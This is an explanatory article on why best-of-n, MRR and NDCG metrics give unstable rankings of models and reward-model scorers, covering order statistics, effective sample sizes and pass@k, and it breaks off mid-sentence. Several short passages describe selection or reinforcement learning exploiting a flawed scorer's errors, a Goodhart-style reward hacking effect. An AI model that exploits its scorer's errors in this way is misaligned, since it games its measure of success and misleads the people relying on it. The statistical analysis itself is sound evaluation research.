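# Why Metrics Based on One Selected Output Give Unstable Model Rankings

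## What it means for a metric to rest on one selected output

Developers compare AI systems by giving each one the same prompts, reducing its results to one number, and sorting the numbers into a leaderboard. The systems may be language models, search engines, or models that grade the output of other models. An evaluation metric is the rule for computing the number, and metrics differ in how much of the output they use. Some average over many responses to each prompt. Others depend on a single item, such as the first response or the position of one good answer in a list.

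Three common metrics depend on a single item: the best-of-n score, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and, when only one item counts as relevant, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Model rankings based on them may change just because evaluators use different prompts, generate new responses, or score the second-best output instead of the best.

### Why people measure one output

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses to one prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade responses. A larger n raises the expected score but requires more computation, a trade-off that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) formalizes. A larger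 n also makes it more likely that at least one response is correct, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scorer may not select it. If the scorer is flawed, increasing n can even make the selected response worse, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that exploits the scorer's errors. Frauen (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, therefore chooses n from data by estimating the true quality of the selected responses.

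Some companies ship tools that generate several outputs and help select one. When a user runs several coding agents in parallel, the AI code editor Cursor evaluates all the runs and recommends one, according to its version 2.2 release notes, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*. Cursor told users that the judge examines the logic of each solution, explores the codebase to confirm it, and does not specifically optimize for code size, style or cost. Version 3.0 added a command, /best-of-n, that runs one task across several models and compares the outcomes. OpenAI's coding tool Codex also has a Best-of-N feature, but the user picks the output, according to the company announcement in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached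 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a learned scoring model and the computing equivalent of 256 independent samples. Anthropic did not offer that method in the deployed model at the time.

Anyone running such a system uses only the top-ranked response and discards the rest, so a metric that ignores the rest measures the right thing. Best-of-n is also an easy way to test a scorer, because it needs only sampling and sorting. The usual alternative is to train a language model against the reward model and see how it turns out, which takes a full run of reinforcement learning and a good deal of tuning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* that the result of such training may not carry over to another language model.

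Someone searching for a pharmacy's closing time needs only one relevant page, near the top of the results. In *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021) studied a leaderboard for MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of web queries. Each query has exactly one document labelled relevant, and the leaderboard ranks systems by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). They find it plausible that such a user cares about a single relevant document. Click logs and eye-tracking experiments support MRR's other assumption, that attention falls off quickly down the page, although how quickly is open to dispute.

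### One prompt and four responses

Suppose a language model writes four responses to the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" A scorer gives each response a value. Each response also has a reference score, which the experiment treats as its true quality. Reference scores may come from people, a stronger model or a correctness check. Chen and colleagues averaged ten GPT-4 ratings on a scale of one to ten, and the invented numbers here use the same scale.

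| Response | Scorer value | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 2.1 | 9 |
| B: fluent, but credits the frost | 2.0 | 5 |
| C: correct but terse | 1.4 | 7 |
| D: one vague sentence | 0.3 | 4 |

The scorer ranks A first, so the best-of-4 score on this prompt is A's reference score, 9. The scorer value of 2.1 is used only to rank the outputs.

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant item. A, the response with the highest reference score, is in position 1, so if it is the only item counted as relevant, the reciprocal rank is 1. NDCG adds up the relevance of the items in a list, discounting those further down, and divides by the highest total that any ordering could reach. With a single relevant item, it equals 1 / log₂(1 + position), which is also 1 for position 1.

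Swapping the top two scorer values gives B 2.1 and A 2.0, but does not change the responses or their reference scores.

| Metric | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 score | 9 | 5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| NDCG with one relevant item | 1 | 0.63 |
| Mean reference score of the top two | 7 | 7 |

A shift of 0.1 in two scorer values has lowered the best-of-4 score by four points. The score is now below 6.25, the average of all four responses, so on this prompt a random pick would do better on average than the scorer.

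Best-of-4 falls by the difference in quality between A and B, while reciprocal rank depends only on the relevant response's position. If B had deserved an 8.9, the swap would have lowered best-of-4 by a tenth of a point but still halved reciprocal rank. Swapping C and D changes none of the numbers in the table.

The last row is a small example of the top-quantile mean, the average reference score of a fixed top fraction of responses. It stays at 7 because A and B make up the top half in either order. But a best-of-4 system gives the user only one response, so the average of two doesn't measure the quality of what the user receives.

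Benchmarks average over many prompts, which reduces the effect of a single swap. Across 100 prompts, this one moves the best-of-4 average by only 0.04. That can still reverse the order of two models that are 0.03 apart, and a scorer with a near-tie on one prompt probably has near-ties on others, where similar swaps can happen.

Benchmarks also tend to label more responses than the scorer sees at once. Write N for the size of the labelled candidate pool and n for the number of responses on offer. Chen and colleagues labelled 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. With Y(a) for the scorer value of response a and J(a) for its reference score, they define the best-of-n score as

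average over prompts of E[ J(the response with the highest Y among n) ],

where the expectation E runs over fresh draws of n responses. The standard estimate takes every possible subset of n from the pool, finds the scorer's favourite in each and averages the reference scores.

The four responses above form six pairs when n = 2. In the original order, A ranks first in three pairs, B in two and C in one, so the average score is (3 × 9 + 2 × 5 + 7) / 6 = 7.33. Swapping A and B lowers the average to 6.67. This is a loss of 0.67 points instead of 4, because the swap changes which response is selected only in the pair that contains both A and B.

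### Choosing a response and choosing an entrant

A leaderboard built on such a metric involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The scorer chooses one response to each prompt, and after the scores are averaged, someone chooses the model with the top score.

The scorer's choice mainly adds variance. Each prompt contributes the reference score of one response rather than an average of several, so chance variation in the model's four responses and in the scorer's choice between near-ties is not averaged out within the prompt. This variation can raise or lower the result, since the scorer sometimes picks the better response in a near-tie. The reference score plays no part in the choice, so the average does not systematically overstate what the best-of-n procedure delivers. A scorer that keeps picking bad responses will get a low number, and the benchmark is meant to detect this weakness.

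Choosing the top-scoring model on a leaderboard adds bias if readers take its score at face value. They then use the same noisy number both to pick the winner and to judge how good it is. Any luck that helped the model win also inflates their estimate of its quality, an overstatement known as the optimizer's curse.

Ten successive entrants led the MS MARCO leaderboard between August 2020 and mid-February 2021. Lin and colleagues ran three standard significance tests on the leaders because, they write, announcements of a new "state of the art" hardly ever include one. The improvement over the first leader was significant on all three tests only from the fifth leader onwards. The fifth leader's MRR was 0.024 higher than the first's, on a test set of more than 5,000 queries.

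Choosing a response and ranking models can also call for different evidence about the scorer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge that gives all four the same top mark. The selection is then random, with an expected quality of about 0.74. The same judge may still agree well with the reference scores over a whole dataset, because it gives high marks on easy prompts and low marks on hard ones. That agreement can be good enough for ranking whole models, but it does little to help a user get the 0.90 response.

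### Three ways of testing whether a ranking holds

Rank stability is how much the order of models stays the same when an evaluator changes part of the measurement, such as the prompts, the responses, or the position in the scorer's list.

Drawing new prompts shows how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts in the benchmark. The simplest measure of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average tends to fall from the average over an unlimited number of similar prompts. It equals the standard deviation of the per-prompt results divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If best-of-4 scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2 points, and 400 give 0.1. Testing two models on the same prompts makes the estimated difference between them more precise, because a hard prompt tends to lower both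 scores and much of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Fresh prompts cost money, so researchers often use the bootstrap to simulate drawing new ones. From 100 observed prompts, a computer draws 100 with replacement, so some appear two or three times and about 37 do not appear. It recalculates every model's score on this new set, records the ranking, and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The leading model's lead is fairly safe with respect to the choice of prompts if it stays first in 950 of the 1,000 resamples, but not if it does so in only 550. Landesberg also uses 1,000 resamples, and keeps all the responses to a prompt together when drawing because they are not independent. The bootstrap cannot add kinds of prompts that the benchmark lacks.

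Drawing new responses means running the language model again on the same prompts. A second set of four answers about autumn leaves might contain two as good as A, or none. When the entrants are scorers, drawing different subsets from the labelled pool is a substitute that takes less work, provided that n is well below N (if n equals N, there is only one subset). This test isolates the noise from sampling responses, which a bootstrap over prompts mixes with the differences between prompts.

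The last test evaluates the second-ranked response while keeping the prompts, responses and scorer values the same. Chen and colleagues did this with ten reward models. The two orderings in the example could come from two rival scorers, one ranking A ahead of B and the other ranking B ahead of A. The A-first scorer would win 9 to 5 on first choices but lose 5 to 9 on second choices, and the two would tie on the mean of their top two.

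That reversal is complete and involves no random draw, which is why a failure on the second-choice test is harder to interpret than a failure on the others. Testing with new prompts or new responses doesn't change the target, so any change in the ranking is sampling noise. Testing the second choice does change the target. A reversal on one set of prompts could therefore mean that one scorer is better at finding the winner and another at finding the runner-up, or it could be luck. Repeating the comparison on fresh prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

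Each test produces a second ordering, and a rank correlation measures how closely it matches the original. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's version replaces each entrant's score with its position and computes an ordinary correlation between the positions. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of entrants that kept their order, subtracts the number that changed order, and divides by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, allows for ties. Landesberg uses it on the responses within each prompt, where ties are common because the judge in the main experiment gave only about 20 different values.

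Neither Spearman's nor Kendall's correlation gives extra weight to the top ranks. With four entrants, swapping first and second place lowers Spearman's to 0.8 and Kendall's to 0.67, and so does swapping third and fourth. With ten entrants, swapping two adjacent places lowers them only to 0.99 and 0.96, even when the swap changes the winner.

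## What choosing the top-scored response does to the measurement

The noise in the best-of-n score on a single prompt depends on the number of candidates and how closely the scorer's values follow quality. If scorer values and reference scores are jointly normal, a short derivation gives the mean and variance of the best-of-n score. Joint normality roughly means that each follows a bell curve and that the average reference score rises linearly with the scorer value.

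### Deriving the mean and the variance

Consider all the responses that a language model might write to one prompt. Their reference scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between their scorer values and their reference scores. This is a correlation within one prompt, so a scorer gets no credit for giving high values to easy prompts. Let Z be a response's scorer value, measured in standard deviations above or below the scorer's average. Under joint normality, every reference score is a sum:

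reference score = μ + ρσZ + ε

The term ρσZ is the part of quality that the scorer value predicts. The remainder, ε, has mean zero and variance σ²(1 − ρ²), and is independent of Z. When ρ is 0.3, ε accounts for 91% of the variance in quality.

The scorer picks the response with the largest Z. Since ε is independent of Z, the winner's ε is an ordinary draw, with the same mean and variance as any other response's. Only the Z term changes. It is now the largest of n standard normal values, an example of what statisticians call an order statistic. With eₙ for its mean and vₙ for its variance, the selected response has

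expected reference score = μ + ρσeₙ

variance = σ²(1 − ρ²) + σ²ρ²vₙ

The selected response's reference score is the concomitant of the largest order statistic, which is the second measurement of the item that scored highest on the first. In *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, Pham (2020) credits both formulas to the statisticians David and Galambos and uses them to build a fast search algorithm.

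The largest of n values equals x when one of them is x and the other n − 1 fall below it. Any of the n values can be the largest, so the density of the maximum is nΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. The mean of this density is eₙ. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) evaluates the integral numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results up to n = 200 and uses numerical integration for n between 200 and 2,000. Numerical integration also gives vₙ, and the values below agree to within 0.002 with a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

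| n | eₙ | vₙ | Variance of selected quality, ρ = 0.3 | Variance of selected quality, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.492 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 0.295 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.184 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 2.827 | 0.154 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The last two columns are fractions of σ², the variance of a response picked at random.

The variance of the largest scorer value, vₙ, falls by more than two thirds between n = 4 and n = 256. With a weak scorer, the variance in the quality of the chosen response barely changes. At ρ = 0.3, it goes from 95% of a random response's variance to 92% over the same range, and it can never go below 91%, because the ε term does not depend on n. So a benchmark that grades a weak reward model on its top-scored responses has almost as much noise per prompt as one that grades random responses. With a strong scorer (ρ = 0.9), the variance at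 n = 256 is less than a third of a random response's.

Suppose σ is 2 points on a ten-point scale. Using a scorer with ρ = 0.3 to choose among 16 responses then gains an average of 0.3 × 2 × 1.766 = 1.06 points over a random pick. The result on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

### How often the better scorer ranks first

A second scorer with ρ = 0.40 gains 1.41 points, so the true gap between the two scorers is 0.35 points. If each scorer chooses from its own 16 responses to every prompt, their choices are independent, so the variance of the difference is 4 × (0.937 + 0.887) = 7.30 and the standard deviation is 2.70 points per prompt. Prompt difficulty doesn't affect this, because μ is the same for both scorers and cancels in the difference. Dividing 2.70 by the square root of the number of prompts gives the standard error, and comparing that with the gap gives the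 chance of a correct ranking.

| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better scorer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.54 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | over 99.99% |

The value of σ does not affect the last column, since it multiplies the gap and the noise equally.

A scorer with a correlation of 0.40 improves on random choice by a third more than one with a correlation of 0.30, which is a large advantage. Leaderboards often have to separate entrants that are much closer. For scorers with correlations of 0.30 and 0.31, the same calculation gives a 55% chance of ranking the better one higher with 100 prompts and a 66% chance with 1,000. Reaching 95% would take about 16,000 prompts.

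If the normal model holds, sampling more candidates makes a correct ranking more likely. The gap between the scorers is proportional to eₙ, which grows with n, while the noise shrinks slightly. For the 0.30 and 0.40 scorers and 100 prompts, the chance of a correct ranking is 77% at n = 4, 90% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 256. The instability in this model comes from recording only one response per prompt when the scorer predicts little of its quality, not from selecting responses with extreme scores.

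### Giving both scorers the same candidates

Benchmarks for reward models usually have every scorer choose from the same responses. This doesn't change the expected gap between two scorers, because each scorer's average depends only on its own correlation with quality. But it makes the measured gap less noisy, because a pool with unusually good responses raises both results, and the difference is zero on any prompt where both scorers pick the same response.

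In *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, Liu and Chamberlain (2019) analysed the same structure in a business setting. A company has N proposed changes to its product, estimates the value of each with some error, and adopts the M with the highest estimates. Their formula for the average true value of the adopted changes is the concomitant formula in different notation, where less estimation error corresponds to a higher ρ. A constant bias in the estimates doesn't affect which changes are adopted, just as adding two points to every score doesn't affect which response is picked. When they compare two levels of error on the same set of proposals, the two outcomes have positive covariance, so the sum of their variances is only an upper bound on the variance of the difference. They write that the actual variance is much lower in practice.

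The size of the reduction depends on how often the two scorers choose the same response. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) gives the probability, for normal variables, that the item ranked highest on one measurement has a particular rank on the other. If the 0.30 and 0.40 scorers make unrelated errors, their scores correlate at only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and they choose the same response out of 16 on about 9% of prompts, compared with 6% if both chose at random. The chance of a correct ranking at 100 prompts rises from 90% to roughly 92%.

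Scorers with similar training may share many of their errors. If they agreed on half the prompts, the chance would be roughly 97%, because the expected gap would be the same but there would be much less noise. So the calculation that assumes independence underestimates the chance for a benchmark with a common pool, though only slightly when the scorers have little in common. A common pool also has its own sampling error, since a different set of responses could favour a different scorer.

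### Averaging the top k responses

Another way to cut the noise is to grade each scorer on its k highest-ranked responses. Their average reference score is

μ + ρσ × (average of the k largest Z values) + (average of k values of ε)

The k values of ε are independent, so their average has variance σ²(1 − ρ²)/k. The Z values come from the same sorted list and tend to rise and fall together, so averaging reduces their part of the variance by less than a factor of k. With 16 candidates and k = 4, that part falls from 0.295 to about 0.12, whereas dividing by four would give 0.07. This makes little difference for weak scorers, because ε makes up most of the variance.

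However, averaging the top four responses narrows the gap between the scorers. The second, third and fourth largest of 16 standard normal values average 1.28, 0.99 and 0.76, so the mean of the top four is 1.20, compared with 1.77 for the largest alone. This mean multiplies ρσ for both scorers, so the difference between them shrinks in the same proportion. The table continues the example with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40, 100 prompts and separate pools of 16.

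| Responses averaged (k) | Expected gap, in points | Standard error | Chance that the better scorer ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 16 | 0 | 0.07 | 50% |

Averaging the four top-scored responses instead of using only the top one shrinks the gap between models by a third but halves the noise, so the ranking improves. Going from four to eight makes the ranking worse because the gap then shrinks proportionally more than the noise. Averaging all 16 candidates makes the scorer's ordering irrelevant. With a weak scorer and 16 candidates, it is best to average the top four or five, roughly a quarter of the pool.

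With small n there may be no benefit. In a table from the University of Washington, the two largest of four normal values average 1.029 and 0.297, so their mean is 0.663. Grading on the top two of four instead of the top one removes 36% of the gap but only about 28% of the noise, and the chance of a correct ranking falls from 77% to 75%. The same trade-off applies to the top-quantile mean, including RETA, the version Chen and colleagues published.

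### Where the normal model breaks

The fall in vₙ depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If scorer values followed an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the variance of the largest would instead rise with n, from 1.42 at n = 4 to 1.64 at n = 256. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) prove a general result about such cases in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*. In their setup, an unknown common level shifts all n values up or down, and an observer who sees only the largest must infer the level. They count an observation as more accurate if it gives fewer false negatives at every rate of false positives.

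With normal noise, the largest of n values determines the level exactly as n goes to infinity. Logistic noise looks similar but has exponential tails, so some uncertainty about the level remains even in the limit. With Gumbel noise, which follows a skewed bell curve with a longer right tail, the largest of 1,000 values is exactly as informative as a single value. With exponential noise, the largest value becomes less informative as the sample grows. When the largest value can't determine the level even in the limit, the second largest value in a very large sample is more informative than the largest, and the third largest is more informative still.

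That result concerns what the highest score indicates about the level of all the scores. The quality of the selected response does not depend on the scorer's own distribution, because stretching or squeezing the scorer's scale without reordering the responses does not change which one is selected. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) similarly proves that the probability of picking a response from the best few per cent depends only on the copula, the relation between score and quality once each has been converted to percentiles.

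Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the best-of-n score in a form that shows which part of the relation counts. Let Q(u) be the average reference score of responses at percentile u of the scorer's ranking, with u running from 0 to 1. Then

best-of-n score = ∫ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, 47% of winners come from the scorer's top 1%. In the normal model, Q(u) is μ + ρσΦ⁻¹(u), which keeps rising up to u = 1. Quality may not keep rising with a real scorer, and ordinary accuracy figures might not show this, because they average over responses that best-of-n almost never selects. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses can change the best-of-n score by at most 1.6% of the quality range at n = 16 and 23% at n = 256.

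#### A curve that flattens or bends at the top

If the relation between score and quality flattens among the highest scores, adding candidates eventually stops improving the selected response. Chin and colleagues give the Frank copula as an example. With its parameter set to 5, the Kendall correlation between scorer and quality is 0.46. If success means picking a response from the best 10%, their limit formula gives a success rate of about 40%, even with infinitely many candidates. Taking the top four instead gives an 87% chance that at least one is in the best 10%. Ledford and Tawn (1998) derived the limiting behaviour of the concomitant (here, the quality of the top-scored response) for a wider range of relations between the extremes of two variables.

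If Q turns downward, adding candidates eventually lowers the best-of-n score. One more response changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The probability that the current winner lies below percentile u and the new response above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which peaks at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of going from 16 to 17 candidates therefore depends mostly on whether quality is still rising around the 94th percentile, and the effect of going from 256 to 257 depends mostly on whether it is still rising around the 99.6th. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that the best-of-n score never falls if Q never falls, rises to one peak and then declines if Q does, and changes direction no more often than Q does.

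In the normal model, the scorer with the higher ρ is better at every n. Once the curves can bend, one scorer can be better at n = 4 and another at n = 256, even with unlimited prompts. A reversal between two values of n that persists on fresh prompts is therefore a real difference between the scorers, which a steadier metric would hide. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different measure, how often the selected response beats an ordinary one. Best-of-n is optimal on that measure if n suits the scorer, but it still selects poor responses when n is too large. A benchmark that tests all scorers at n = 256 may rank them differently from one that tests each at its own best n.

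#### Heavy-tailed errors

One cause of a bend is a scorer that occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. If one response scores far above the others, either it is very good or its error was very large.

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is less likely by a growing factor, so high quality becomes the better explanation for a top score, and the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, each extra unit is less likely by a constant factor, and expected quality levels off below the maximum. With power-law errors such as Student's t, a huge error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and expected quality falls back to that of a random pick.

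Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates and six levels of correlation between scorer and quality. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), the score began to fall at all six correlation levels. With 30 degrees of freedom, the score was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation made the downturn later and milder but did not prevent it.

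Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that strong optimization against a flawed reward can drive true value to zero, though true value can also grow without limit if the flaw is less severe. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that best-of-n is safer than such training. For rewards with sub-Weibull tails, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws, the bound on the expected reward grows only as a power of log n, and the severe form of the collapse does not occur. This is reassuring about how far selection can drift from the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected response is better than a random one, which a ranking of scorers requires.

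#### Unequal noise

Even normal errors can make the selected response's quality fall as n grows, if the errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that the selected response's quality then converges to the quality level with the noisiest scores, so if the worst responses have the noisiest scores, the scorer ends up choosing them. In six simulations where noise decreased as quality rose, four showed a clear downturn. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of quality, which put best-of-n below random choice. One of the failing scorers still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a scorer can fail this way even when its average accuracy is respectable. When noise increased with quality, quality was still highest at n = 512 in all six simulations.

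Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the case where answers are simply right or wrong. Correct answers have normal scorer values with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have μ_w and σ_w. With few candidates, the higher mean usually wins. With many, the wider spread does, because the largest value in each group grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

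n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The crossing point is extremely sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and σ_c = 1, it comes at about 23 candidates if σ_w is 1.4 and about 260 if σ_w is 1.3. The two maxima are equal at this point, which may not be exactly the best n.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination can make the top-scored answer more likely to be wrong as n rises, and some of the accuracy curves did fall.

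#### How often real scorers bend

Gui and colleagues found that downturns were rare. They tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses as ranked by the reward model was no worse than the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a coding benchmark. One of them, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others were worse than a random pick at every n above 1, and InternLM2-7B lost 17.1 points. Rank accuracy predicted which cases would go wrong almost as well as a statistic computed from the top of the ranking alone, so the hidden failures possible in theory were uncommon in this sample.

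A sample of 32 responses, though, is too small to reveal a fault confined to the top 1%. Gui and colleagues also ran four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems with 256 responses each, and none of the eight curves had a statistically clear downturn when the reward model received both the question and the answer. The one clear failure came when they gave the Tulu reward model only the answer. Correctness on the MATH-500 problems peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at n = 256. The failure disappeared when they hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the altered format may have caused it.

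## How the number of prompts and labelled responses sets the noise

A user of best-of-16 sees one response, but a benchmark can use many more to estimate the average quality of the responses selected this way. Suppose an evaluator has labelled 256 responses to a prompt. The obvious method is to split them into 16 groups of 16, take the response the scorer rates highest in each group, and average the reference scores of those 16 responses.

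*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard estimate over all subsets. It gets more out of the same labels because each response appears in many subsets and the labels can be reused for every n up to N. The reference scores came from a second reward model, trained on separate data, because selection had already exploited the first model's errors. The estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64.

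### The weight of each response

A pool of 256 has about 10²⁵ subsets of size 16, but nobody has to go through them. The response that the scorer ranks i-th wins a subset if it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are N − i responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, its share of the wins is

wᵢ = C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

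The best-of-n score for the prompt is the weighted average of the reference scores, using these weights. For the four answers about autumn leaves and n = 2, the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, which match the counts of pairs. The top response always has weight n/N. If the scorer gives several responses the same value, each should get the average of their weights, which is what random tie-breaking would produce.

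The estimate is unbiased unless an evaluator uses the same noisy judge scores both to pick the winner and to grade it. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that when a judge has scored every candidate K times, those scores alone can give an unbiased estimate only for a system that selects with fewer than K scores per candidate. At least one score therefore has to be held out for grading.

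Unequal weights make an average noisier than an equal average over the same pool. The effective number of responses, 1 / Σwᵢ², is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same variance. This formula assumes that the part of quality the scorer can't predict varies equally at every rank, and it ignores the small part the scorer can predict. The last column below is calculated from the weights and is not a published result.

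| n, with N = 256 | Weight of the top response | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 256 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 111 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 30 |
| 64 | 25% | 7 |
| 128 | 50% | 3 |
| 256 | 100% | 1 |

At n = 16, the all-subsets method reduces noise about as much as averaging 30 responses per prompt, nearly twice the 16 winners from separate groups. The best-of-n estimate relies on a single response per prompt only when n equals N. Chen and colleagues paid $199.30 for their 25,600 labels, but a best-of-256 score on that benchmark would use only 100 of them, one per prompt.

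The effective number depends on n as a fraction of N. When n is half of N, the weights are close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the effective number is about 3 whatever the size of the pool. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares image generators on 398 prompts with at least 32 images each, and uses best-of-16 for the main test. Bhatnagar notes that the curves contain no resampling noise because they average over all subsets. The noise from drawing those particular images remains. With a pool of 32, a best-of-16 score is effectively based on about three images per prompt, and the best-of-32 score at the end of the curve is based on one.

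### When the selector is a perfect checker

Benchmarks in coding and mathematics often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This is the best-of-k score for a scorer that never ranks a wrong response above a right one. *WebGPT*'s estimator has a counterpart for this case in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of the N responses are correct, the estimate is

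pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct response. Adding up the weights of the top c ranks gives the same result.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ, where p̂ = c/N is the observed success rate, is too low on average because it allows the same wrong response to be drawn twice. With one correct response out of four and k = 2, it gives 0.44, while the estimator gives 0.50.

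With a perfect checker, the estimate depends only on c, the number of correct responses. Near-ties between a good and a bad response can't affect it, because the checker always ranks the good one higher. The remaining noise comes from random variation in c, and it can still be large. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, so its true pass@16 is 81%. With 16 responses, the estimate is either 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.39. With 32 responses the standard deviation is 0.22, and with 64 it is 0.14. Averaged over 100 such problems, the estimate would have standard errors of 3.9, 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

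*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k has high variance when k is close to N, which makes rankings unstable, and that this variance has no closed formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), however, gives an exact formula, derived from the number of responses two random subsets share. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing between 2k and 4k responses per problem. That is enough for a benchmark with many problems, but a single problem's score would still be imprecise, as the example above shows.

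A model can do well on pass@k and badly on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of model A, which solves each question 10% of the time, and model B, which always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. A averages 10% and B averages 50%. With a reliable checker and enough attempts, A reaches 100% and B stays at 50%.

Real selectors fall between random choice and a perfect checker, and the choice of selector can decide which model comes out ahead. Bhatnagar asked how many images a base model must generate for the selected one to match a single image from a version trained further with reinforcement learning. With a perfect selector, the base model needed 7.5 images. With a vision-language model as the selector, it was still behind at 32.

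### More prompts or more responses

In the earlier example, 100 prompts with 16 responses each gave a 90% chance of ranking the 0.40 scorer above the 0.30 scorer. With 256 labelled responses per prompt for each scorer, the response noise falls by a factor of about 30, and the ranking would almost certainly be correct if the gap between the scorers were the same on every prompt. But one scorer may be better on recipes and the other on tax questions, so the ranking can also depend on which prompts are chosen. Labelling more responses to the same prompts doesn't reduce that source of noise.

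Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark average into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the answers to each question. Applied to best-of-n with P prompts and an effective number of responses m, the split is

variance of the average = (prompt variance + response variance / m) / P

Prompt variance is how much the true best-of-n score differs between prompts. Response variance is how much the quality of the selected response would differ if the model answered the same prompt again. Using more prompts reduces the noise from both, while using more responses per prompt reduces only the noise from response variance.

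Miller's example uses right-or-wrong questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every answer counts equally in this example, so m is the number of answers per question. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Adding more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

For best-of-n, the first extra responses are unusually valuable because doubling the pool from n to 2n raises the effective number of responses per prompt from 1 to about 3. Doubling the number of prompts instead requires the same number of labels and halves the variance. The larger pool therefore reduces the variance more if prompt variance is less than a third of response variance, and extra prompts are better otherwise.

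#### How many prompts it takes to separate two scorers

The same split gives a sample size. Miller's formula, with the usual 5% rate of false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, becomes

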